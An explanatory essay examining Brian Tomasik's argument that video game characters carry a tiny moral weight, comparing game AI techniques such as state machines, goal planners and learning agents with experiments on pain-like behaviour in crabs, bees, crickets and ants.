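# Moral weight and the complexity of behaviour: game characters compared with animals

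## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Moral weight is how much a being's good or harm counts compared with that of others. Much of the writing on it concerns animals, including whether a pig's pain counts as much as a person's and whether an insect's counts at all. A small part concerns video game characters. Brian Tomasik, an American researcher who writes about reducing suffering, holds that a single game character deserves a moral weight that is extremely small but above zero, because its behaviour is a very crude version of what animals do when they pursue goals and avoid damage.

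Tomasik put the claim to a wide audience in a 2014 Vox interview with Dylan Matthews, *This guy thinks killing video game characters is immoral*. He argues for it more fully in an essay on his website, *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?* The Vox headline overstates his position. When Matthews asked whether it is moral to kill such characters, Tomasik answered that it depends on how sophisticated the character is and whether killing it corresponds to anything harmful. He gives the simplest characters almost no moral weight. He says a character that plans its moves to dodge the player's attacks "might be marginally ethically relevant", and somewhat more so if injuries lower its health level.

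He told Matthews that the characters in present-day games resemble animals in the way that two dots and a smile resemble a detailed picture of a face. The dots and the curved line share very little with the picture, but they are where the eyes and mouth would be, so people see a face. Similarly, the dodging character has a rudimentary goal and a rudimentary form of self-protection, but lacks nearly everything else that these involve in an animal.

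Comparing a smiley with a portrait conveys the size of the gap well, but it is a little misleading. Both are pictures, and one just has more detail, so accepting the comparison means accepting the disputed claim that characters and animals are the same sort of thing at different levels of detail. A sceptic would instead compare a portrait with a living person, and would point out that no amount of extra detail makes a portrait feel anything.

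Tomasik supports the claim by comparing what animals and programs consist of. A brain consists of cells, which consist of molecules and atoms, and a game character consists of program code running on logic gates, which consist of transistors. No single atom or transistor feels anything. Tomasik argues that if unfeeling parts do not disqualify the animal from having moral weight, they cannot disqualify the character. That seems right as a reply to "it's only code", but it gives his claim little support on its own, since the same argument applies to a spreadsheet. His case also has to rest on the patterns that the parts form, and on some reason to think that those patterns matter.

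A programmer can make a character squint and scream when a bullet hits it, without any underlying process that connects the damage to the scream. Tomasik treats that as acting, like an actor dying on stage with the sword tucked under his arm. The resemblance that interests him is in the processes. The character actually loses health points, and in some games the loss changes what it does next.

### The terms

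The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines having moral status as counting morally in one's own right, at least a little. An animal has moral status if there is some reason to avoid its suffering for its own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. A car has no moral status, so if scratching it is wrong, the wrong is done to its owner.

A being that has moral status counts morally, and its moral weight is how much it counts. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some philosophers hold that moral status itself comes in degrees and reserve "full moral status" for the highest. It is not obvious what comes in degrees on this view, and *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status* (Timmer 2023) is devoted to that question.

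In this report, a game character is a figure in a video game that the program controls, rather than the player. Gamers call it a non-player character (NPC), though they often reserve that term for friendly or neutral figures. Tomasik mainly means enemies, because there are more of them and players harm them more. He mostly leaves out the figure the player controls, because its planning happens in the player's head. That makes it more like a spoon or a shovel, an extension of the player's body.

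Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. On the usual understanding, whether something is sentient is a matter of fact, even if nobody can find out. Tomasik uses the word differently. He thinks consciousness is something people attribute to physical systems, with more or less justification, and that deciding how much to attribute to a system is partly deciding how much to care about it. He is therefore proposing that people extend a concept, and some concern along with it, very slightly further than they now do, rather than reporting a discovery of feelings in video games.

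Behaviour is purposeful when a goal explains it well and it changes with circumstances to reach that goal. Behaviour is welfare-relevant when it involves registering, avoiding, repairing or learning from what is good or bad for the one behaving. A dog that limps to keep weight off a cut paw shows both.

### The argument in steps

Tomasik does not number his premises, but the argument needs roughly these:

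1. Animals have moral status, and part of the reason is that they behave purposefully in ways that bear on their own welfare.
2. Such behaviour comes in degrees, from the very crude to the very complex.
3. Some game characters show it to an extremely faint degree.
4. Whatever has a morally relevant feature to some degree has moral weight to a corresponding degree.
5. So some game characters have a moral weight above zero, and it is extremely small beside an animal's.

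The main objections each deny one of the premises:

- Only feelings matter, and purposeful behaviour is at best evidence of them (against premise 1).
- No sound measure of complexity exists, so nobody can rank animals and programs on one scale (against premise 2).
- The character only looks as if it had goals and could come to harm (against premise 3).
- Below some minimum, a feature earns no weight at all (against premise 4).
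- Equal suffering counts equally, however simple the sufferer (against premise 4).

Someone who thinks the weight is exactly zero could arrive there through the first, third or fourth of these.

Premise 1 is more disputable than it seems. Many people who care about animals would say that they care because animals can suffer, and that goal-seeking matters only as a sign of that. The chapter *Moral Status*, from Cambridge University Press, takes a strict form of this position. It argues that all and only sentient beings have moral status, because moral status requires interests and only sentient beings have interests. Tomasik answers partly by reporting his own concern. He writes that he realised he would still care somewhat about animals if they learned nothing and merely followed rules that their genes had fixed in advance. Perhaps many readers would agree, but they may be picturing an animal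 that also feels pain. If so, the thought experiment has not separated following rules from feeling pain, as it needs to.

He also came to accept premise 2 gradually. When a friend suggested in 2009 that simple agent-like Python programs might have some moral significance, he thought the idea was crazy. At the time he assumed that the processes behind morally important emotion were fairly precise and either present or absent. Reading neuroscience persuaded him that they lie along a continuum, and by early 2014 he had begun to apply this idea to games.

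The argument depends most on premise 4, which resembles a principle that other philosophers accept. In *Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status*, Lovering (2004) describes a principle he finds common among philosophers, that an entity's degree of moral status is proportional to the degree to which it has morally relevant properties, up to a threshold. Above the threshold, having more of these properties adds no status. The proportional part sets no minimum, so even a very faint trace of a relevant property would give an entity a very small degree of status, as Tomasik wants.

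One could stipulate a minimum degree of the relevant property, below which a being has no moral weight, but this raises a problem familiar from debates about other thresholds. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* discusses why a being that has some property to a given degree should have moral status when another that has it to a slightly lower degree has none. The problem helps Tomasik against anyone who agrees that crude goal-seeking is the right sort of feature but requires more of it before anything counts. It helps him much less against someone who says that the relevant feature is feeling and that a game character has none, because the line between some feeling and none is far from arbitrary.

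Even if we accept all four premises, "extremely small" is still vague. The premises imply that less of the feature means less weight, but not how much less, so a character with a millionth of an animal's complexity need not have a millionth of its weight.

### Smaller harms and discounted harms

David DeGrazia's *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?* (2008) distinguishes two ways a being can count for less than a person. On the model of unequal consideration, the same harm counts for less when it happens to a being of lower status. On the model of unequal interests, equal harms count equally, but people often matter more because they often have more at stake.

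Suppose someone hits a human and a raccoon, and pretend that suffering comes in units. If each blow causes 5 units, a believer in unequal consideration can still say that hitting the human is worse. She might give the raccoon's suffering a fifth of the weight of the human's, so that the human's counts as 5 and the raccoon's as 1. A believer in unequal interests has to say that the two blows are equally bad. He can say that hitting the human is worse only if it causes more suffering. For example, the human might also feel humiliated and lie awake over it, and so suffer 10 units while the raccoon suffers 5.

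The two models are easy to confuse because they usually agree in everyday cases. They can give different answers when the animal has more to lose. If the raccoon would suffer 10 units and the human 5, discounting the raccoon's suffering to a fifth reduces it to 2, so the human takes priority. Equal counting would give priority to the raccoon.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral status comes in degrees. Shelly Kagan's *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* summarises his case that animals have moral standing but a lower moral status than people. DeGrazia's 2008 paper sets out considerations for and against degrees of status. Douglas reports in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* that DeGrazia later tentatively defended an "Interests Model", on which all sentient beings have the same moral status, though some are owed more.

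Tomasik's claim about games is a form of unequal consideration. In the essay, he thinks of a violent death as terrible relative to the character, something it would give up almost anything to escape if it could understand the choice. But because the character is so simple, he gives even the worst that can happen to it almost no moral weight.

Tomasik would probably not want to rely too heavily on the distinction between a system suffering less and its suffering counting for less. DeGrazia's two models require a measure of harm that can be established before deciding how much to care about the one harmed. Tomasik doubts that such a measure exists, since he denies that pain has an objective magnitude. If the amount of suffering in a system is itself partly a decision about how much to care, the two become harder to tell apart.

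The choice still matters a good deal for the objection from equality. Someone who accepts Tomasik's picture of the harm as grave, and also insists that equal suffering counts equally, has to treat the death of a game soldier as being as bad as the death of an animal. Hardly anyone will accept that. They are likely to argue instead that the game soldier does not suffer, which gives it zero weight, or that it suffers only a minute amount, which is the unequal-interests version of Tomasik's own conclusion.

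### What the claim leaves aside

Whether violent games harm the people who play them is a separate question. Tomasik mentions the conflicting studies on games and real-world violence but sets that dispute aside, along with worries about addiction. A philosopher can also think an act in a game is wrong without thinking the character matters for its own sake. Christopher Bartel, in a guest post for the blog Aesthetics for Birds, accepts that game characters are only images but argues that what a player does to them can still be wrong, just as it can be wrong to harm a photograph.

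When a game runs overnight on a tester's machine, with the computer playing both sides and nobody watching, there is no player who could become callous or be criticised for their attitude. If the characters have any moral weight of their own, they still have it. The example therefore separates the question of whether the characters matter morally from questions about the player.

Tomasik told Matthews that killing a single game character is no big deal, but that the total over tens of millions of players may become "something nontrivial". He still would not place game violence among the world's most pressing ethical problems. In the essay, he ranks current game characters well below insects and suggests plants as a closer match.

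He also doesn't think games are special. Load balancers, which spread work across computers, and query optimizers, which look for the fastest way to answer a database request, also pursue something like a goal and adjust to circumstances. By the same reasoning, anyone who gives a game character a little moral weight for its planning should give some to these programs too. He chose games because they are familiar and people can watch the behaviour on a screen, which makes it easier to have moral intuitions about it. He concedes that what people see may mislead them, since a game character looks far more like an animal than a search engine does and may draw more sympathy than its program warrants.

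## What game characters do, from walking enemies to planners

In Tomasik's view, the concern a game character warrants depends on what its program does, and two characters that look equally alive on screen can run on very different programs. It helps to ask what information each program takes in, what it stores from one moment to the next, and what options it selects from.

### Enemies that walk and turn

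The squirrels in *Squirrel Eat Squirrel*, a 396-line practice game from a programming book by Al Sweigart, are among the simplest game characters. They wander onto the screen and occasionally change direction at random. If one touches the player's squirrel, it either gets eaten or does damage, depending on which of them is bigger. The squirrels don't detect where the player is or try to avoid being eaten. Tomasik's essay on his site Reducing Suffering compares them to bodies in space, where the Earth absorbs a small asteroid but a larger planet would smash the Earth.

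The Goomba, the squat brown enemy in *Super Mario Bros.*, walks in one direction until it meets an obstacle and then walks the other way. The program tracks its position, its direction and whether it is alive. The Goomba makes no choices, since a collision always has the same result. Tomasik remarks that a bouncing ball is arguably more complicated. He also mentions the air station in *Crystal Caves*, a piece of equipment that explodes if the player accidentally shoots it. The station "dies" much as a Goomba does when Mario lands on it, but nobody feels sorry for the station. The Goomba probably seems more like a victim mostly because it has a face and feet.

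The Hammer Bros., hammer-throwing turtles in the same game, turn to face Mario and start to chase him if he waits long enough. This requires the program to track Mario's position. Tomasik thinks this brings them closer to the point where it is useful to describe an enemy as believing and wanting things, which Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance.

Lakitu, who rides a cloud and drops spiny creatures on Mario, follows him more closely. The program subtracts one character's horizontal position from the other's, and if Lakitu is at least 60 pixels away and still moving away, it turns him back. The program acts to keep the distance between them small, which is about as simple as goal-seeking can get.

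Bowser, the boss, looks far more formidable, but little of his behaviour depends on what Mario does. He paces around a starting point, and his program picks how far he may stray more or less at random from a list of four distances. A partly random timer sets off his jumps. He turns round if Mario gets past him. A player could easily mistake this for a fighter assessing an opponent.

### Hit points

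Many games give a character hit points, a number that falls when the character is injured. The character dies when it reaches zero. Tomasik treats this number as an explicit record of how well the character is doing. A boss that dies after three sword strokes has such a record too, even if the game never displays it. The Goomba has the simplest version, which records only whether it is alive or dead.

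Hit points record damage, but recording damage is different from responding to it. The tread on a tyre records wear, and nothing in the tyre acts to prevent it. Hit points support Tomasik's case much more when they, or a threat to them, change what the character does. In turn-based games such as *Pokémon* and *Super Mario RPG*, an opponent may use its turn on a move that only strengthens its defences. It gives up the chance to do damage now and takes less damage later. We would call that a trade-off in an animal, but the game's program may be picking from a short list of moves by a fixed rule, without comparing the two outcomes.

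Tomasik's most specific example of damage affecting a choice comes from the code of *Revenge of the Titans*, a strategy game in which drones rate buildings by a formula:

rating = cost × (damage ÷ maximum hit points) × factor × distance modifier

Suppose two buildings are equally far away and the extra factor is the same for both. One cost 1,000 and has lost 2 of its 5 hit points, which gives a rating of 1,000 × 2/5 = 400. The other cost 2,500 and has lost 1 of its 5, which gives 2,500 × 1/5 = 500. A drone that picks the highest rating goes to the second building, although the first is more damaged.

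The drone quite possibly chooses buildings to repair, although Tomasik's description of it selecting a building to target sounds like an attack. If "damage" in the formula means what the building has already lost, an undamaged building scores zero, which would be an odd way to choose what to attack. Giant Bomb, a games site, also lists a structure in the game that produces drones to repair damaged buildings. Whether the drone attacks or repairs, the damage seems to be the building's and not its own. The drone's behaviour is purposeful but not welfare-relevant, so it supports less of Tomasik's argument than a Pokémon that raises its defences.

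### State machines

Game developers have long controlled their characters with finite-state machines, which are lists of states with rules for moving between them. In Tomasik's example, a character in the state "hungry" eats if it finds food and then moves to the state "full", in which it ignores food. A guard might patrol until he sees the player, then attack, then flee once he has fewer than 20 hit points. Tomasik sees a resemblance to emotions, because an emotion also inclines an animal to do certain things in certain situations.

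Tomasik accepts that labels can make a program sound more complex than it is. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), he imagines a program with a stored value called "mood". The program smiles if the value is "happy" and cries if it is "sad". It consults its own internal state, which some people regard as the mark of consciousness. Tomasik would not call it appreciably conscious, because checking a stored value is one of the most basic things software does. Renaming "sad" to "B" and "cry" to "print 2" would not change how the program works. The labels "hungry" and "flee" could also be renamed without changing how a program works, as could the functions FaceEnemy and KickObstacles in the code of the shooter *Doom 3*.

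State machines also become unwieldy as characters become more lifelike. A machine with 10 states can have up to 90 transitions, and an eleventh state adds up to 20 more. Grand Text Auto (2008), a blog about games and digital fiction, explains that a single machine for everything a character does would be extremely hard to manage, and that any change could produce unexpected results. For *No One Lives Forever 2*, a spy game from 2002, the programmer Jeff Orkin instead gave each character several goals that competed for control, each with its own small machine.

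Even the small state machines became bloated. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin 2006) describes unfit policemen in the game who stopped every few seconds during a chase to catch their breath. No other characters did this, but the machine for chasing still needed an extra branch to check whether the character was out of breath. The machines also shared no information. Only the one for working recorded that a character was sitting at a desk, so when the player shot him, he finished his work, stood up, pushed in his chair and then fell to the floor. The shot had registered, since it eventually killed him, but nothing connected it with what his body was doing at the time.

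### The soldiers of F.E.A.R.

For the 2005 shooter *F.E.A.R.*, Orkin's team moved most of these decisions into a planner. He told GameSpot that in the older kind of system, a character with an active goal runs through steps the programmer has fixed in advance, including any branches. A planner instead uses goals and possible actions to work out a sequence of steps during play.

A goal is a state of the world that the character is supposed to bring about. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the character can do it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Suppose a soldier's goal is to kill the player, but his gun is empty. Attacking would achieve the goal, but its precondition is a loaded gun. The effect of reloading is a loaded gun, so the planner has the soldier reload and then attack. If the player is close enough, the soldier can also achieve the goal by hitting him, which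 needs no bullets. Developers assign a number to each action, and when several sequences would work, the planner looks for the one with the lowest total.

The planner represents the world as a short list of values, such as whether the target is dead, whether the weapon is loaded, and which marked position the character is at. The list has one slot for a weapon and one for a target, so a soldier facing two enemies can plan about only one of them. Another part of the program chooses the target.

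Orkin demonstrates the system with three characters. A character without goals stands still. He then gives a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, patrolling and killing the enemy. The soldier walks through a warehouse until he sees the player, then fires. The assassin runs through the warehouse cloaked, sticks to a wall, and jumps down to attack with his fists. The rat patrols and never attacks, because none of its available actions could kill anyone, so the planner finds no plan for that goal and falls back on patrolling.

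The rat looks like a harmless animal, although its goals are as murderous as the soldier's. So behaviour can be a poor guide to what a program is set up to achieve. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge the moral weight of characters by watching them, though in a game they can at least check the code.

The planner also makes a new plan when an action fails, which is a clear case of purposeful behaviour. If the player holds a door shut with his body, the soldier tries to open it and fails. The program records the failure and makes a new plan, and the soldier kicks the door. If that fails too, he dives through the window.

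The soldiers also protect themselves. They dodge when the player aims at them and take cover when they can. A soldier who gets shot in cover fires blindly for a while, which makes him harder to hit. A soldier in danger runs away if the program can find a safe path, and otherwise hunkers down. Orkin writes, "We want A.I. to value their lives". To make the soldiers dodge, the team added one goal and two actions, a shuffle and a roll.

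The word "goal" can be misleading here. The system also has a goal called Death, which makes a character who has been killed collapse in a way that suits his posture. In Orkin's diagram, Death has priority 100 and working at a desk has priority 8, but this does not mean that the soldiers want to die more than they want to work. The goals of dodging and killing need to be interpreted with the same caution. They still differ from Death in an important way, because the soldiers manoeuvre in several ways to avoid being shot but do not look for ways to die.

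Orkin also stresses that older techniques could have produced any single behaviour in the game. The planner mainly saved the developers from writing out how all the behaviours combine. So two soldiers could fight in exactly the same way, one by searching for plans and the other by following a very long list of rules. If moral weight depends on behaviour, they should have the same weight. Tomasik cares about the processes behind the behaviour, so he could give them different weights, but he would then have to explain what is special about searching.

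### Characters that learn

The blocked door affects what a soldier tries next, but being shot does not train him to behave differently in future. Norns, the small animals that the player raises in the 1996 game *Creatures*, do learn from what happens to them. The player teaches them words and strokes or slaps them with a hand-shaped cursor.

*Creatures* (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996) describes each Norn's brain as having about 1,000 simulated neurons in nine groups called lobes, with roughly 5,000 connections between neurons. *The AI of Creatures* (Zucconi, 2020) gives the exact number in the first generation as 952 neurons. Simulated genes set these numbers, so later generations can differ.

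The Norn's senses are heavily simplified. A neuron for each kind of object switches on when an object of that kind is in view, so the Norn has no image to interpret. It attends to one object at a time, and 640 of its neurons learn to recognise combinations of up to four inputs. These feed a lobe of 16 cells, each of which stands for one action, such as walking west or activating the object. The Norn performs the action whose cell is most active.

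A Norn also has drives, including drives to avoid pain and to reduce hunger. The program represents them as concentrations of imaginary chemicals, and two reactions connect them to learning:

- drive raiser → drive + punishment
- drive reducer + drive → reward

When a Norn does something and gets hurt, the injury raises its pain drive, and the same reaction releases the punishment chemical. Punishment strengthens the inhibitory connections between the situation and the action the Norn chose. Only recently active connections are sensitive to this, and their sensitivity fades, so punishment mostly affects whatever the Norn has just done. In a similar situation later, the cell for that action receives more inhibition, and the Norn is more likely to do something else.

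Every connection has two strengths, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly. After one bad experience the Norn strongly avoids repeating the action, but the avoidance fades towards a long-run average unless the bad experiences continue. It can also apply what it has learned to new things. If it has had bad experiences with things that stare and with big green things, both sets of experiences will affect how it treats a big green thing that stares.

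The second reaction needs some of the drive to be present, so food rewards a Norn only if it is hungry. Norns therefore learn to eat only when they are hungry. Tomasik's state machine does the same thing because a programmer wrote the rule, whereas a Norn has to learn it.

Of the characters described so far, the Norn has the best claim to welfare-relevant behaviour. It even has a crude immune system that makes antibodies against simulated bacteria. Steve Grand, who designed the game, was willing to call Norns alive. A Stanford University page on *Creatures* quotes him as saying, "I certainly think of them as creatures, not computer code."

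Grand and colleagues are more cautious in their technical paper. They say that the brain model is not ambitious and that the way it learns is "primitively Behaviorist". They saw Norns cooperate in playing with a ball, and chases that seemed to result from unrequited love, but they admit that observers may have read much of this into the behaviour. They say that Norns appear to learn, but they don't report any measurements of how well. They also say that sales figures would be their results. The game had sold 600,000 copies by October 1998, according to Times Higher Education, which shows that people enjoyed it but is little evidence about the Norns themselves.

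Reinforcement learning, a standard method in artificial intelligence, is a more general version of the same idea. At each step the program is in some state, takes an action, ends up in a new state and receives a number called the reward. It adjusts its behaviour to get as much reward as it can over time:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

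In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, in which the program can learn after every step. In its simplest form, it keeps an estimate V(s) of the reward it can expect from each state s onwards, and corrects the estimate as follows:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The new state is s′, and α sets how fast the program learns. The part in brackets is the difference between the outcome and the program's earlier estimate. For example, an enemy might start with an estimate of 0 for standing in a doorway. The player shoots it there, which gives a reward of −10, and the enemy ends up in a state that also has an estimate of 0. If α is 0.1, the estimate for the doorway falls to −1. A few more shots will lower it further, and the enemy will tend to stay out of doorways.

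Tomasik argues that programs of this kind have very small but nonzero moral importance. One of his reasons is that, according to neuroscientists, the brain's dopamine system learns by a form of the temporal-difference method. He writes in his essay on games that most game characters, thankfully, do not yet learn this way.

If a game character learns, it matters when the learning happens. A studio can train a character before release and then freeze its program. An enemy trained this way may have learned to stay out of doorways, but it learns nothing when the player shoots it, and the game may no longer calculate any reward. If the harm lies in the punishment, most of it happened in the studio, and shooting the finished character is more like shooting a soldier in *F.E.A.R.* A Norn, by contrast, keeps learning during play, so the player's slaps are part of its training.

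A negative reward is also weaker evidence of something like pain than it may seem. In a task with no end, adding 10 to every reward turns a reward of −10 into 0 but does not change the best way to behave. The minus sign alone therefore does not distinguish a punishment from a smaller reward. In *Creatures*, reward and punishment are separate chemicals that act on different kinds of connection. The program therefore treats bad outcomes differently from smaller good ones, though this does not prove that a Norn feels pain.

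### Acting and reacting

The same game character can combine genuine reactions with the mere acting that Tomasik sets aside, such as a scripted scream. A player of *F.E.A.R.* wrote on a forum that the soldiers give each other orders and then carry them out. Orkin explains that the program first selects what the squad will do and then picks lines to match. When only one soldier of a squad is left, he calls for reinforcements, but the game has no mechanism for sending any. The player soon runs into more enemies anyway and assumes they are the reinforcements.

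The team handled pain similarly, by having a comrade ask a wounded soldier how he is, where possible, instead of having the soldier cry out. The soldier answers that he is hit or that he is all right. This exchange probably makes him seem more human than anything else he does, but the dialogue system was completely separate from the planner. The developers had to attach the lines to the code by hand, and it took a lot of trial and error to stop soldiers from asking after a comrade whose limbs had just been blown off. The planner does make the soldier roll out of the line of fire, though this looks less like suffering. So someone who judges by how human the behaviour seems will sympathise most in response to the dialogue, which has the least to do with protecting the soldier.

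The same question arises for characters that speak through a language model, a program that generates text. Suppose the model only writes the lines, and a state machine still controls how the character moves and what it does when hurt. The character might plead movingly for its life, but the pleading would not affect what it does. For Tomasik's purposes, it should count for about as much as the same character without the pleading. A developer could instead send the model a description of the character's injuries and surroundings and have the game carry out the action it selects. The language model would then be part of how the character protects itself. Telling these designs apart requires knowing what the model receives and what its output controls. A simple check is to switch the model off and see whether the character still takes cover.

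A recording of a game shows a character's behaviour without running the process that produced it. In a video of *F.E.A.R.*, the soldier still rolls away, but nothing is working out how to avoid a bullet. In his essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives such recordings less moral weight than the game itself, though he is unsure whether they have any. He also offers a good argument against caring about the images. A film of a real and painful death could be identical in every pixel to a film of an actor who is enjoying himself. If playing a film recreated a little of what it shows, playing either one would have to recreate both agony and enjoyment.

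Some games save only which buttons the player pressed and when, and create a replay by running the game again with the same input. The replay looks like a recording, but the soldier's program makes all of its plans again. Anyone who gives the original fight a tiny moral weight should probably give the replay the same weight, even though it seems odd that watching a replay could wrong a soldier.

Tomasik suggests that what matters may be how the character would have reacted to different treatment. A character recoils when the player hurts it. It would not have recoiled if the player had left it alone, and if the player had hit it somewhere else, it would have recoiled there. But a video shows the same thing whatever the viewer does.

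This test handles videos well, but it is far too easy to pass. The scripted scream passes, since the character would not have screamed if nobody had shot it. A doorbell and the air station in *Crystal Caves* also pass. Even recoiling in the right place may require only five stored animations and a rule for choosing between them.

A stricter test would be whether the different reactions help the character. The soldier at the blocked door tries one way after another to reach the player, and when he rolls away from a shot, he is less likely to be hit. The scream also depends on the shot, but it doesn't help the character who screams. The Norn passes an even stricter test, because the way the player treats it now changes how it will behave later.

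The test also has to cover more than outward behaviour. Suppose a vet gives a dog a drug that paralyses its muscles but does not dull its pain. The dog will lie still whether or not anyone cuts it, but it can still suffer. The difference between being cut and not being cut is in what happens inside the dog. With a game character, one can look for such differences in the program.

A harder problem is that the test makes the harm depend on things that never happen. A player might attack through the left-hand door after a developer has deleted the code the soldier would need to respond to an attack from the right. The soldier dodges and dies just as he would have with the full program, and the computer carries out the same steps. But he would not have reacted properly to an attack from the right, so by Tomasik's test he seems to matter less. It is strange that unused code could make his death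 worse.

Tomasik could reply that the unused code helps determine what the soldier was doing. The soldier was avoiding an attacker if he had the code, but otherwise he was only making certain movements when someone came through a certain door. This reply is reasonable given Tomasik's view that calling something sentient is partly a choice about how to describe it. It would not satisfy someone who thinks suffering is simply a fact about what is going on at the time, because exactly the same things happened in both fights.

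## Purposeful behaviour in animals that bears on their welfare

Biologists who study animal pain have much the same difficulty as someone watching a game soldier. A crab that pulls away from an electric shock may be in pain, or it may be reacting as automatically as a Goomba that turns round at a wall. A crab has no code to check, so researchers have looked for behaviour that a simple reflex could not produce.

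A reflex can protect the body without relying on feeling. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, point out that a hand that touches a hot stove starts to pull back before the person feels any pain. They also describe experiments in which severed octopus arms pulled away from a pinch. So pulling away from damage is weak evidence that an animal feels anything.

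Robert Elwood, a biologist at Queen's University Belfast, has spent much of his career looking for better evidence of pain in crabs and prawns. In *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (2025), he argues that pain needs extra nerve circuits, which would not have evolved unless they helped the animal in ways a reflex could not. Pain probably helps the animal avoid the danger in future and look after its wounds. If so, pain should change the animal's priorities, and the change should outlast the injury.

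### Trading one good against another

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one unless they have another to move into. They prefer flat periwinkle shells to grey top shells. Elwood and Appel (2009), in *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, used this preference to test whether leaving a shell after a shock is just a reflex. They wired the shells and gave crabs ten 8-volt shocks, 20 seconds apart. Eight of the 22 crabs in top shells left, compared with 4 of the 33 in periwinkle shells. All the crabs that received no shocks stayed in their shells.

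Most of the shocked crabs also stayed in their shells, but when the researchers then offered them a new shell, they approached it sooner than crabs that had not been shocked, spent less time inspecting it and were more likely to move in.

If leaving were a reflex that depended only on the shock, crabs should have left both kinds of shell equally often. A reflex also wouldn't make them keener on a new shell after the shocks had stopped. But the difference between the shells is fragile evidence. Birch and colleagues give its P value as 0.047, which means that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty if the type of shell had no effect. If one of those eight crabs had stayed in its shell, the P value would have been above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Elwood and another colleague later conceded that the wires may have touched the crabs more closely in the top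 shells, which would have made those shocks stronger.

In a later experiment, researchers varied the smell of the water and raised the shocks step by step to 25 volts. In water with no added smell, 95 per cent of the hermit crabs left their shells, but only 41 per cent left when the water smelled of a predator. Elwood concludes that the crabs were weighing the shocks against the danger outside. Birch and colleagues are less convinced, because a strong smell of mussels, which the crabs might eat, also kept them in their shells, so perhaps any strong smell has this effect.

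Some apparent trade-offs involve no weighing. The nematode worm *C. elegans* puts up with more danger when it is hungry, but Birch and colleagues cite research which found that hunger dampens the worm's detection of threats. The worm therefore doesn't have to compare its hunger with the danger.

Bumblebees provide better evidence of weighing. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested 41 bees from eight colonies. Each bee could drink from two feeders of one colour, which held a 40 per cent sugar solution, or from two of another colour, which held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent depending on the group. In the first stage, all the feeders were at room temperature. In the second, the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C.

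When all four feeders held the same solution, the bees made 50 per cent of their feeding visits to the first pair before it was heated and 30 per cent afterwards. But the weaker the solution in the cool feeders, the more willing the bees were to drink from the hot ones. The test for this trade-off used 32 bees and gave a P value of 0.039, so the statistical evidence is only a little stronger than for the hermit crabs. The hot stage also always came second, so practice could explain some of the change between stages, but not the drop from 50 to 30 per cent, since heat was the only relevant difference between those feeders.

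Bees can't tell how sweet an unscented solution is without tasting it, and at first the bees often landed on a feeder and left without drinking. By the last foraging trip, the average number of such landings had fallen from 2.45 to 1.09, which suggests that the bees had learned to recognise the feeders by colour from a distance. If so, their choices depended on memories in the brain, and not just on nerves responding to heat. A bee could still in principle compare heat with sugar without minding the heat, and Gibbons and colleagues call the results consistent with a capacity for pain but not proof of it.

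### Caring for an injury

*A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes an experiment in which researchers put acetic acid or caustic soda on one antenna of each glass prawn. The prawns flicked their tails, which is probably just an escape reflex, but they also showed a more complicated response, grooming the treated antenna and rubbing it against the tank. Applying a local anaesthetic first reduced all of these behaviours. However, Birch and colleagues report that other researchers tried something similar with three related species and saw no grooming or rubbing.

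A 2026 experiment on house crickets is more persuasive. In *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, a University of Sydney team touched one antenna with a hot probe, touched it with an unheated probe, or left it alone. Every cricket received all three treatments, and the experiment was fully blinded, so the researchers' expectations should not have affected the scoring. According to Newser, the crickets groomed the antenna at about twice the rate after the hot probe as after the other treatments, and for roughly four times as long. Down To Earth reports that the extra grooming tapered off over several minutes.

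The comparison with the unheated probe shows that the crickets were not just reacting to touch. They also groomed mainly the heated side, which general agitation would not explain. But a built-in routine for cleaning whichever part sends the strongest damage signal could produce the same result. The crickets groomed just as much in stressful surroundings as in calmer ones. The researchers present this as consistency, but it also means that the experiment found flexibility only in where a cricket grooms, not in whether it puts off grooming for something more urgent.

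Injuries can also affect insects for days. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, cut off one foot in some black garden ants, burned a foot in others and left a third group uninjured, with 70 to 100 ants per group. They put the ants on a plate that slowly heated up. Four days after the injury, ants with a missing foot began to speed up at 36 °C, while uninjured ants did so at 38 °C. Burned ants did not speed up until 40 °C, the opposite of what one would expect if the burn had made them more sensitive. When the researchers measured time spent moving instead, both injured groups reacted at a lower temperature than the uninjured ants.

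The lasting effect on an ant of losing a foot is hard to explain as an immediate reflex. It could still come from nerves that have become easier to trigger, without the ant feeling worse. Even jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, become more sensitive after some kinds of harm.

### Avoiding a place and seeking relief

An animal that learns to avoid a place where it was hurt is using past experience to protect itself, but this learning is hard to demonstrate. Shore crabs like to hide in the dark, so researchers offered them two dark shelters and gave them repeated 10-volt shocks in one. After the first couple of trials, shocked crabs became more likely to switch shelters. However, the crabs could run between the shelters during a trial, so they may simply have gone back to the one they had been in last.

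To rule this out, the researchers put a screen between the shelters during training and then let the crabs choose freely. Of 66 crabs, 36 went first to the safe shelter and 30 to the one where they had received shocks, about the split expected by chance. Birch and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that crabs can't learn to avoid a place, because the task was harder than the earlier one.

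Experimenters in Buenos Aires gave one group of crabs shocks in a light chamber and another group the same shocks in a dark chamber. A day later, the first group took longer than the second to enter the light chamber. General stress can't explain the difference, since both groups received the same shocks. The crabs must have linked the shocks to the place, although such learning might happen without feeling.

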